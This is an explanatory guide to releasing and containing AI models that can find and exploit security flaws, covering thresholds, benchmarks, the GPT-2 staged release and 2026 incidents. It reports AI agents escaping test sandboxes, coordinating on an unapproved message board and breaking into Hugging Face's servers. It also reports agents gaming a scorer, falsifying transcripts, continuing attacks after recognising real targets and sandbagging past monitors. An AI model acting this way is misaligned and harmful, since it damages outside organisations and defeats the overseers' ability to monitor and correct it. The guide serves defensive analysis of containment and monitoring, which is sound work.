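# How to Develop, Release and Monitor AI Models That Can Find and Exploit Security Flaws

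## What security-relevant capabilities are and why their release needs care

A security-relevant capability is an AI model's ability to do work that could seriously harm or protect computer systems, such as finding flaws in software or carrying out an intrusion. The models discussed here are general-purpose language models, which also draft letters and write business software. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), the AI company Anthropic attributed one such model's security skill to its general strength in coding and reasoning. A company trying to build a better programming assistant may therefore also produce a model that is better at finding security flaws, and then has to decide who may use it and for what.

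### Flaws, exploits and patches

Suppose a company sells appointment software to medical clinics. When a patient logs in, they see a page whose address ends in the number of their appointment record, say 1041. The programmers forgot to make the software check that a record belongs to the person who has logged in, so a patient who changes the number to 1042 can read a stranger's record.

The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw that lets someone do what the system should forbid. Until the company learns of it, no fix exists and the flaw is a zero-day. (NIST, the US standards institute, also includes hardware and firmware flaws in its definition of a zero-day attack.) A short program that counts through the numbers and saves every record that comes back would be an exploit. When the company learns of its mistake, it adds the check and sends the clinics a corrected version, called a patch,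 which protects only the clinics that install it.

Real patches can be just as small. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) looked up the fix for a flaw that Anthropic's model had found in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The maintainers had added one check to code about 27 years old. Without that check, an attacker could crash the machine remotely.

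An exploit is usually only one step in an attack. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, describes how an attacker picks a target, looks for a weakness, builds and uses the means to exploit it, and then keeps access long enough to steal or destroy something. The review found that AI systems can help at several of these steps, with the strongest evidence for finding vulnerabilities.

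Suppose someone gives a model the code of the appointment software, asks whether one patient can read another's record, and wants a script that proves it. The company's own tester has good reason to ask, because a working script shows that the flaw is real, and running it again after the patch shows whether the fix works. A thief would ask in the same words. The request doesn't show whether the sender has permission to test the system, or whether they will report the flaw or sell the records, and anyone can type "I am authorised to test this system". Security work is dual use, meaning that the same knowledge serves defenders and attackers.

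A model that refuses every request to find or exploit security flaws also turns away the people who would have fixed them. Bengio and colleagues note this drawback and leave open whether AI will help attackers or defenders more. Defenders can find and fix a flaw before anyone abuses it, but their tools must be reliable enough for hospitals and power grids, while an attacker can use a tool that fails half the time. There is no standard way yet to assure the reliability defenders need.

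### Misuse and unauthorised action

In the clinic example, the danger comes from a person. A model can also cause harm that nobody asked for while carrying out a legitimate task. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a notice about a forthcoming model, named both dangers and pointed out that the second arises inside the company as well as after release.

Bengio and colleagues cite a developer's report from November 2025 that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the work in an intrusion, with people stepping in only for critical decisions. As of February 2026, they knew of no real-world attack that an AI system had carried out from start to finish. Five months later, AI agents (models that work through long tasks with software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was running them in a security evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation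 of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how the agents coordinated the hack over several days on a message board that nobody had approved.

The two dangers need partly different measures. Checking customers' identities may keep out the thief, but it won't stop an agent from straying from its task. Cutting a model off from the internet during tests contains the agent but doesn't affect what customers later ask the model to do. Monitoring can help with both. The dangers can also be hard to tell apart. For example, the clinic company's tester might send an agent to search a copy of the software for flaws, and the agent might find a password for the live system and try it there. The tester meant no harm, and the company had authorised a test, but not one of the live system.

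### Who controls what

The developer is the organisation that trains the model and decides on its release. It controls the training, the tests before release and the safeguards, meaning measures that stop, limit or detect harmful use or action. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can also watch what users do and cut them off, but in either case it cannot repair the appointment software.

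A deployer uses the model in its own operations or in a product. Developers are also deployers when they run their models internally. The deployer decides what the model can access, which matters most for the second danger. New Zealand's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), in *Frontier AI* (2026), advises organisations that use AI to look for vulnerabilities to run it in an isolated test environment, under an account with only the permissions it needs. It also warns them that the AI company may end up with their source code.

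How much outside evaluators can learn from testing a model depends on the access its developer gives them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes three levels of access. At the lowest level, evaluators can only send the model questions and read its answers, with minimal information about how it works. At the highest, they can examine its internals and get comprehensive information. A finding of "no dangerous ability" is therefore much weaker evidence at the lowest level than at the highest.

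Only a program's maintainer, who may be a large company or a volunteer, can put a fix into the official version. So people who find flaws usually practise coordinated disclosure, which means they report the flaw privately and withhold the details until a fix is ready. But maintainers can't control how many reports arrive. Willison quotes Daniel Stenberg of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, who was spending hours a day on AI-assisted reports, many of them "really good". Maintainers also can't make anyone install a patch. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Claude Mythos Preview with Cybersecurity Capabilities but Withholds Public Access* quotes a commenter who pointed to hundreds of millions of embedded devices that will run vulnerable software more or less forever. Where patches can be installed, speed matters because, as the NCSC observes, AI shortens the time between the discovery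 of a flaw and its exploitation.

### From internal use to downloadable weights

Developers can choose how openly to release a model. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options in use between 2018 and 2022 from fully closed to fully open. The table gives a simplified version. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run it.

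| Release choice | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Its own staff and systems | Anything, including shutting the model down |
| Selected partners, on controlled servers | Organisations it has approved | Monitor, limit or end each partner's use; change the safeguards |
| Public, on controlled servers | Anyone who signs up | The same, but for many more users about whom it knows less |
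| Downloadable weights | Anyone with the hardware | Publish a new version, which users may ignore |
| Fully open, with training data and code | Anyone with the hardware, who can also study how the model came about | The same |

A developer can also choose two rows at once, offering the public a version with all its safeguards on and approved defenders a version of the same model with fewer. It can move down the table over time, but it cannot move back up once the weights are out. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of open-weight risk. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) points out that people who download a model can retrain it, strip out its safeguards, merge it with others and upload the result, and that the developer's tests of the original do not carry over to these modified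 versions.

People want open weights for the same properties that make them risky. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five: broader access, easier customisation, the ability to run the model locally, and the developer's inability to withdraw it or to monitor its use. A hospital's security team might choose an open-weight model because running it locally keeps confidential code in the building. Tse and colleagues count such defensive use among the benefits of openness. They add that running and retraining the largest models takes so much computing power and expertise that, for now, the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced attackers.

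*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) puts rough numbers on part of this range. It sets exposure to misuse at 1 for public access on controlled servers and 2 for open weights. For vetted access, it uses 0.001 for low-skilled attackers, who rarely pass identity checks, and 0.09 for states, which can pose as legitimate customers. These figures are modelling assumptions, not measurements, and 2 looks low for open weights, since nobody can reverse their release. The ninetyfold gap within vetted access is more instructive, because it reflects how vetting works least well against the most capable attackers. The paper puts internal use at roughly zero, but this counts only the risk from insiders and thieves. It leaves out unauthorised action by the model, and OpenAI itself was running the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

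Limits on access can also fail. Solaiman recounts how Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on a server in 2022, intending to release the weights later. Someone leaked them after 12 days.

### The staged release of GPT-2

The idea of releasing a model step by step goes back to GPT-2, a text-writing model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. Fearing misuse, OpenAI at first published only a small version, with 124 million parameters (the individual weights). Versions with 355 million and 774 million followed, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, came out in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's account of the process, explains that the gaps between releases left time to study risks and benefits as the models grew. In August, OpenAI wrote that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the 774-million version, might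 still change its plan for releasing the full model.

OpenAI's partners at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the model's writing. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down and 6.07 for the one below that. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to release the full version. Partners at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain the model to write propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but considered that rate too low to rely on the detector alone.

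Nobody found out whether the delay prevented any harm. OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" but conceded that it could not be aware of every threat, and it had little means of checking how people used weights they had already downloaded. Other groups had meanwhile released larger models, so the staged release did not hold the technology back for long, though it did set a precedent. Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, which staged the release of its own model, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded OpenAI's intent but had to "question whether all the fanfare was warranted".

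### The releases of 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave it to selected organisations for defensive work. InfoQ reported that commenters brought up GPT-2 and wondered whether the decision was marketing. The warnings about GPT-2 concerned possible future misuse, whereas Anthropic could point to specific flaws that maintainers had confirmed and patched. Willison granted that calling a model too dangerous to release is a good way to create excitement about it, but he thought the caution was justified.

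On 9 June the company released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class, with safeguards that route certain requests to a weaker model. It suspended access three days later, after a US export control directive. By October, Anthropic was offering models of this class to vetted security teams again.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its next model had reached the level it calls Critical for cybersecurity. It confirmed the rating on 1 September, the first time it had rated any model Critical. Two days later it released the model broadly as GPT-6 Astra, at first limiting the most advanced security work to a small group of testers. The rating is OpenAI's own and does not translate into Anthropic's classes, so it is little evidence of which company's model was more dangerous. The broad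 release came only five months after a developer first held back a model because of its hacking ability.

Such a release follows a rough order. The developer measures what the model can do, since every later choice depends on the result, and keeps the model contained during development. It then decides who gets the model first, builds safeguards into the public version, has people try to break them, and gives vetted defenders a less restricted version. After release, it monitors use and repairs the safeguards when someone gets around them. In practice the steps overlap. Every repair needs testing, and containment has to be ready before the hardest tests begin, since the Hugging Face break-in happened during a measurement.

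## Measuring what the model can do

A capability threshold is a level of ability, defined in advance, at which a developer must have stronger safeguards. People at the company judge whether a model has reached it by considering test results and expert opinions, since no single test score marks the threshold. OpenAI's decision to rate GPT-6 Astra as Critical for cybersecurity involved a good deal of both measurement and judgement.

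### The developers' thresholds

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives two conditions for the Critical rating, either of which is enough. The first is that the model can, without human intervention, find unknown flaws "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working exploits for them. A hardened system, unlike the clinics' appointment software, has extra layers of defence, so one flaw is rarely enough to take control of it.

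The second condition is that the model can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish. It is given only a general goal, such as getting the patient records out of a certain hospital.

Neither condition contains a number, so OpenAI has to decide how many systems count as "many", how much protection makes a system hardened, and how sure it needs to be. On 7 August, when OpenAI could not yet rule out a Critical rating, it paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. If it had waited until it was sure, its staff would have used a Critical model for more than three weeks under protections meant for a weaker one.

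Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, defines its cyber threshold by the harm that could follow. A model reaches "Cyber uplift level 1" when it helps enough with high-impact cyberattacks to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. A model that could write exploits for hardened browsers might meet OpenAI's threshold on that basis alone, but Google would still need to estimate how much damage attackers could do with those exploits.

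Google also sets alert thresholds, which should trip before a model reaches the level. When a model trips one, the company examines it more closely and plans a response. Google may reset the alert if it finds the model is still far from the level. In April 2026, Google added a lower tier of "tracked" levels for some risks, but not for cyber.

The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no cyber threshold. Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns sabotage by AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research. Anthropic covers cyber offence in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to comply with a California law.

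Anthropic also writes that it cannot specify in advance which tests will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It stopped naming the tests beforehand in October 2024 because its most accurate ones kept changing. That is reasonable when tests go out of date within months, as several of OpenAI's did, but it leaves outsiders with less to hold the company to.

### Which version to test

A model with its safeguards on refuses many of the requests in a cyber test, so a low score may reflect refusals rather than a lack of ability. Suppose a model can solve 80 of 100 tasks, but its safeguards block 70 of those 80. It scores 10%, even though anyone who gets past the safeguards can use it to solve all 80.

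Developers therefore measure capability with the safeguards off, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) calls standard practice for cyber evaluations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, and that Fable has the strong safeguards that allow a public release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, 5.1, reports tests of Mythos to show what the model can do and tests of Fable to show what the public will get. The benchmark results that OpenAI published on 1 September likewise show Astra with the access OpenAI gives to vetted defenders, not the default version.

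Turning off a model's safeguards makes testing it riskier. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran Mythos 5 without safeguards and with internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

A score can also be too low because the model deliberately underperforms. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this in tests and hide it, the company's monitors failed to detect it. OpenAI's other tests found that Astra respected restrictions more than its predecessor did, but the monitors alone cannot confirm that a low score reflects the model's actual ability.

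### Known flaws

Flaws that have already been patched are convenient test material because the testers know what the right answer looks like. The benchmark ExploitBench uses 41 of them, all from V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model receives the source code, a short description of the bug and the patch that fixed it. It has to turn the flaw into an exploit, but it doesn't have to find the flaw itself.

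The benchmark divides that job into 16 steps. The early ones include reaching the faulty code and making the program crash. Later the model must read and write parts of the computer's memory that should be off limits, and finally run arbitrary code. The model gets five attempts at each flaw, and every step it reaches in at least one attempt counts. If it runs arbitrary code even once, it gets credit for all 16 steps. The final score is the average over the 41 flaws.

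Take an invented model that fully exploits 30 flaws and reaches 8 of the 16 steps on each of the other 11:

(30 × 1 + 11 × 8/16) / 41 = 35.5 / 41 = 86.6%

This model took full control in 30 of 41 cases (73.2%), and may have needed several tries for each. Treating 86.6% as its success rate in attacks would therefore overstate its ability.

Astra scored 100%, even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tried. Researchers call such a test saturated, because it can no longer measure whether the next model is better or how far Astra's ability exceeds the hardest task. OpenAI had already retired two older cyber tests for the same reason, both of which it had used for the lower rating of High. A perfect score also doesn't establish the Critical rating, since every task comes with a description of the flaw, and V8 on its own lacks some of the defences of a complete browser.

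The score may also be too high. In one task, Astra failed to build a working exploit from the assigned flaw, which dated from 2023. It then took control through a different V8 flaw, catalogued in 2024, that it recalled from training. This takes skill, but a model can't recall a flaw that has never been public. OpenAI warns that exposure to known flaws in training may have inflated the result.

ExploitGym is a larger benchmark with stricter scoring. Its 869 challenges cover 502 flaws in ordinary C and C++ programs, 181 in V8 and 186 in the kernel (the core) of the Linux operating system. The model is given an input that triggers the flaw and has to turn it into an attack that retrieves a secret string from a remote machine. There is no partial credit, and an AI judge checks that the exploit used the intended flaw. Under these rules, the invented model would score at most 73.2%, and Astra would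 get no credit for using the 2024 flaw. Astra still outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, with less output.

ExploitGym was also the test OpenAI's agents were taking when they broke into Hugging Face. The company tested Astra on an updated version that stays offline throughout each run.

### Flaws too new to remember

OpenAI built a second version of ExploitBench to find out how much of Astra's perfect score came from memory. This version used 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra again gained full control much more often than Sol, with far less output. During the test, Astra also discovered two zero-days and used them in its exploits.

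This is better evidence than the 100%, because Astra could not have memorised the 20 flaws and nobody had published the other two. It is still a small test of a single program, and it will go out of date quickly, because OpenAI will need new flaws once these 20 and their fixes appear in training data.

Testing on private software is another way to avoid the problem. SRE-Bench consists of 262 compiled programs built from 19 originals that were never public. The model has to work out how each program functions without seeing its source code. With four tries at each program, Astra solved 99.2% and Sol solved 68.7%, so the test was already nearly saturated when OpenAI first reported it.

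Sandbox Bench, an internal test, leaves more room to measure improvement. It contains 22 challenges based on software like that in OpenAI's own systems, and all but one of the flaws are zero-days. Astra solved 10 and Sol solved 1. Astra did best on runtimes, the programs that execute other programs' code, where it broke four of five. It also broke five of fourteen file parsers and one of three proxies, which control what data may leave a network. This breakdown is more useful than the total for a company that wants to know where its own defences are weak.

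### Long runs against real software

A benchmark indicates where to look for flaws, or at least guarantees that there are some to find. Real attackers have no such guarantee, so OpenAI tested in a laboratory whether Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used, hardened software.

People who use AI for this kind of research normally steer it by pointing it to a promising part of the program and stopping it when it wastes time on a dead end. OpenAI let its experts watch for safety and check the results, but not offer ideas or influence the direction of the work. Astra received a goal, the target's source code, some standard tools and web access, and it could use up to 64 helper agents.

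For one target, a browser, Astra took 29 hours to build a chain of exploits that escaped the sandbox, the barrier between web pages and the rest of the computer. The experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release. They asked Astra to adapt its exploit to that release, which took another 12 hours. If a user opened a prepared HTML file, an attacker could then run commands on the user's machine.

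The other was the kernel of a hardened operating system. Within 12 hours, Astra had found several previously unknown flaws and built an exploit that gave an ordinary user full administrator control. An attacker would first need a way to run programs on the machine. An exploit like the browser one could in principle provide that, but OpenAI did not report combining the two.

These runs are the strongest evidence for the Critical rating because they most closely resemble its first condition. The experts stepped in once, when they noticed the missing protections and set a second task, but this hardly counts against the finding because they gave no hint of how to solve the task. Astra's web access isn't a serious objection either, since Astra could look up techniques but not flaws that nobody knew about.

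OpenAI sensibly withholds the product names and exploit details, because some users may still be running unpatched versions. Outsiders therefore cannot check how well protected the "hardened" targets were. Astra succeeded once on each of two targets, which shows that it can carry out such attacks but not how often it would succeed on others.

### What outside evaluators found

Irregular, a company that tests AI models for offensive use, ran its own evaluation of Astra. Irregular's largest test suite, FrontierCyber, asks models to find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%), and Sol solved 34 (15%). The successes included zero-days in browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One let someone without an account read and change any data in a widely used database system.

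But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven "Elite" challenges. OpenAI reported these results in the same system card that describes Astra breaking into a hardened browser and a hardened kernel.

Both findings can be true, because the two teams used different targets and conditions. Irregular tested Astra without public internet access, while in OpenAI's test it could search the web and command dozens of helpers. "Fully hardened" may also be a higher standard than "hardened". The first browser run shows that this could matter, since Astra needed 12 more hours to deal with the missing protections. OpenAI doesn't explain how the two terms relate, so it is unclear whether Irregular's targets were tougher or its test gave Astra fewer resources.

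A working exploit is also stronger evidence than a failed attempt, because it proves that the model can do the task, while a failure shows only that it didn't under those conditions. So Irregular's result does not refute OpenAI's, but it does make it less certain that Astra meets the threshold. There is good evidence that Astra can break some hardened systems by itself, but less that it can break "many", as the threshold requires. OpenAI still had reason to choose the higher rating. If that rating was wrong, defenders put up with unnecessary friction, but wrongly choosing the lower one would have meant releasing, with weaker safeguards, a model that can break into hardened browsers.

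The evidence on the second condition, carrying out whole attacks from a general goal, is more mixed. On CyScenarioBench, Irregular's suite of long attack tasks, Astra solved 9 of 10 tasks at least once, compared with 6 for Sol, and its average success rate was 59%, compared with Sol's 27%. On a set of shorter tasks, Astra succeeded every time at simulated network attacks but only 52% of the time at evasion, which makes it less dangerous on a network that somebody is monitoring. OpenAI's summary of why Astra is Critical follows the wording of the first condition.

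The UK AISI found that Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic held back in April, was the first to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026, *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*). In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review of public evidence written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho (2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. He found it unclear how much better the model had become at finding flaws in practice.

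Anthropic had presented the model as good at both finding and exploiting flaws, but the two skills carry different risks. A model that is good only at exploiting flaws needs someone else to find them. Every published patch reveals one, so such a model endangers anyone who is slow to update. A model that is good at finding flaws threatens even those who install every patch the day it appears, and it is also the kind defenders most want. ExploitBench gives the model the flaw, so it cannot measure improvement in finding flaws. Later models may have settled the doubt about finding. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, relays Anthropic's report that its November model is better at discovering vulnerabilities.

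Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the trend, but Anthropic's lead over its rivals was shorter than that. On 30 April, about three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the UK AISI published results for another developer's model. That model completed the same simulated attack in 2 of 10 attempts and scored 71.4% on expert-level tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview.

### Model, tools and test protocol

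Astra attacked the browser through a harness, the software that gives a model its tools, runs its commands and feeds back the results. Riegler and colleagues argue that offensive capability is a property of the model, the harness and the test protocol together, and that crediting a score to the model alone will mislead whoever decides on restrictions.

The main experiment used a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, smaller than the full GPT-2 of 2019. The researchers wrote a program of about 550 lines, planted nine flaws in it and built a harness around the model, with pattern-matching rules, hand-made test inputs and a tool that detects memory errors. The whole system found all nine flaws. When the researchers removed the hand-made parts, the model alone could not trigger any of the flaws, although it pointed to the right line of code for two.

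In the full system, conventional tools had done almost all the work, and another component had already found the one flaw credited to the model's reading of the code. Reporting only "9 out of 9" would have made a weak model look highly capable. The researchers had also refined the harness against the same nine flaws, so they do not claim that it would do as well on other software.

An experiment with such a weak model provides little evidence about Astra. AgentFlow, a separate study that Riegler and colleagues cite, is more relevant. It compared results for one model on 89 computing tasks, and the success rate ranged from roughly 20% to 80% depending on the harness. That range is wider than the gap between Sol and Astra on Irregular's main suite.

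The model matters too. On the same 226 challenges, Astra solved two and a half times as many as Sol, and on Sandbox Bench it solved ten times as many. Riegler and colleagues do not claim otherwise. They did not vary the size of the model, and they say they cannot tell whether a larger one would have managed without the harness. Their narrower claim, that a score means little without details of the set-up that produced it, holds up well.

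The test protocol can distort a score too. SEC-bench Pro tests whether models can find 183 known flaws in browser software. Its public grader could not always determine whether a model had found the intended flaw, so OpenAI had to add an AI agent that traced each crash to its cause. An early version of Riegler and colleagues' system reported a perfect score because it read the names of the flaws from comments in the code. In another of their experiments, which tested the safeguards of Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, an AI judge counted 40% of attacks as successes. But a researcher who read the answers counted as successes found nothing in them that would have helped anyone do harm.

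All this makes comparisons between companies shaky. Anthropic also tests its models on ExploitBench and ExploitGym, but it generally uses its rivals' published figures, so a difference of a few points may come from the harness or the number of tries. Results for two models in the same set-up, such as Irregular's 86 and 34, are more trustworthy.

It also means that a developer's result is a lower bound, because someone with a better harness, more computing power or a cleverer approach may get more out of the same model. Knowing this, Google tries to test its models with the kinds of tools and computing power that others are likely to add, and OpenAI gave Astra its highest effort setting and a large team of helpers. But developers can only try the tools that exist at the time. A model that falls short of a threshold in spring may pass it in autumn with the same weights, because somebody has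 written a better harness. Riegler and colleagues want developers to publish their results as lower bounds, along with the test conditions, and to test most thoroughly before releasing open weights.

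## Keeping the model contained during development

A model that can break into hardened software is dangerous even before its release. Its developer tests its hacking ability with the safeguards off and stores weights that a thief could run without the public version's protections. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes Mythos Preview as capable enough to be a target for well-resourced attackers. It also lists the newer risk that the company's own models could hack their way out of its systems.

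### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI ran the ExploitGym benchmark in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without direct internet access. The agents were not supposed to communicate with one another. But they sometimes needed to install software, so the sandboxes could reach a shared internal service that supplied it, and that service could reach the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how agents used this service to exchange messages and escape the sandboxes.

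The problems began in training, two months before the break-in. On 12 May, an agent that needed a file it could not access left a note asking other agents for it. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this at the time, but the leaders who later handled the security response did not grasp its significance. On 27 June, an alert led on-call staff to the message board, and they advised that the test could continue, according to OpenAI's technical report. In early July, the agents' traffic crashed the service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which wiped the board, and resumed cyber tests on 7 July.

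A day later, the agents had a new board and a new route to the internet. On 10 July, one of them found and shared login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed in public. Over the next three days, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, collected more credentials, read some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (Axios, 2026) reported that Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events.

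Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. OpenAI identified the model as its own on 20 July. Its investigation had started with an alert on 19 July about a separate attack, in which agents had taken control of part of OpenAI's research infrastructure.

An experimental model that OpenAI never meant to release drove the attack on Hugging Face, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part. OpenAI says that Astra was not involved, but OpenAI's technical report says that a model from the same family as Astra, with different later training, took part in the attack on OpenAI's own systems.

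### METR's investigation

Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, so many that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR found that roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

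Many of the agents that looked for a way to cheat had tasks that were impossible because nobody could exploit the specified flaw. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the secret strings that count as proof of success. But they assumed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any string obtained in the wrong way. Their efforts to learn how the scorer worked led to the attack on Hugging Face. The agents gained nothing by the attack, because OpenAI's scorer didn't check transcripts.

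OpenAI's figures also suggest that the impossible tasks were a factor. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Some agents refused to take part when they saw what the others were doing. Another stopped because running code on Hugging Face's systems was unauthorised, then carried on when a fellow agent posted "GO".

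METR also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different records, but whether they do needs to be settled, because a monitor that relies on a falsified record can miss what an agent did.

OpenAI limited the investigation to 26 June through 13 July, which excluded the first incidents in training, the attack on OpenAI's own systems and the company's response. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, although METR reports that it lost nothing important beyond what it notes in the text. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected that OpenAI had set very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation.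 For thorough investigations, METR wants to run the models itself, interview staff and search the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The independent evidence of what the agents did in July is therefore good, but the account of why nobody stopped them comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

### Anthropic's three cases

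OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own test records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that, among 141,006 runs, Anthropic found six in which its models had broken into real systems, belonging to three organisations. The models didn't have to escape from their test environment, which was run by Irregular, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left them with internet access. Anthropic had told the models in its instructions that they had no such access.

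In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. It took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of live data. Each time, it eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but continued the attack.

Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model then stole and used that company's credentials. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it later concluded that it was in a simulation. In the third case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the target was real.

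Anthropic initially called these cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure (the model not behaving as intended). A month later, after the UK AISI reported its own incident with Mythos 5, Anthropic also blamed the models. It said they had interpreted evidence in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation, and had been willing to do harm to finish a narrow task. The later explanation is more convincing, because a mistaken belief can't explain why Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that a system was real. The newest model behaved best, but that was a single run, and Anthropic warns against reading much into the comparison.

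The earliest of these incidents happened in April, and Anthropic discovered them in late July. Neither of the two victims it had managed to contact by then had noticed anything.

### What OpenAI paused

After the break-in, OpenAI halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let them resume case by case. It locked away the weights of the experimental model's family. On 25 July, it ended all training and use of the model itself.

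OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a broader pause on 18 August. For two weeks, the company had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August, while smaller-scale training continued. On 1 September, OpenAI was still holding back some experimental runs.

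Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused parts of its development over safety concerns for the first time. The company attributed the pause to the break-in and the early evidence that Astra might be Critical. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". Anthropic also paused cyber tests and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning on unreleased models.

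### Closing the ways out

The shared service was a weak point in OpenAI's network isolation because agents that took control of it could use its internet connection. The company now requires risky code to run inside virtual machines, with one layer of network controls around the sandbox and a separate one around the wider cluster. It is also isolating, restricting or replacing the services that sandboxes can reach. An agent that breaks one barrier should then face another that doesn't depend on the first.

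Limits on outgoing traffic help if an agent gets past the sandbox or a thief is inside the network, because either one needs a connection to attack an outside target or send out stolen files. OpenAI is restricting connections from its research clusters to approved destinations, and Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default.

In Anthropic's three cases, the isolation was missing and nobody had checked for it. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify isolation before every evaluation. The testers should also have the model try to escape under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, and confirm that each task has a solution. They should phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of claims about the environment, which may be false.

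### Protecting the weights

During training, a developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints. OpenAI encrypts Astra's checkpoints, so a thief who copies the files also needs the key. Access controls limit how many people and programs can reach the files. Anthropic has cut the number of human and automated accounts with permanent access to systems that hold weights. The automated accounts matter because an agent or intruder that takes one over gains all of that account's access. In July, OpenAI's agents used captured credentials to read 956 stored secrets on the company's own cloud systems.

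Encryption does not protect against someone who gains access to the running model. According to *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI* (Jungco, 2026), in April Anthropic investigated a report that an unauthorised group had reached Mythos Preview through a vendor's environment, days after the limited release. Such access is less serious than theft of the weights, because Anthropic could still cut the group off.

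### Monitoring that can stop a run

Before July, OpenAI monitored the written reasoning of models in most of its internal coding agents and in many training runs, but not in the tests that led to the break-in. It now monitors all training and testing in which a model at least as capable as Sol can use tools. It also monitors every use of Astra with tools.

OpenAI says small detectors continuously check the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The investigators examine the model's reasoning and actions, and page staff about the most serious cases. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a case is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

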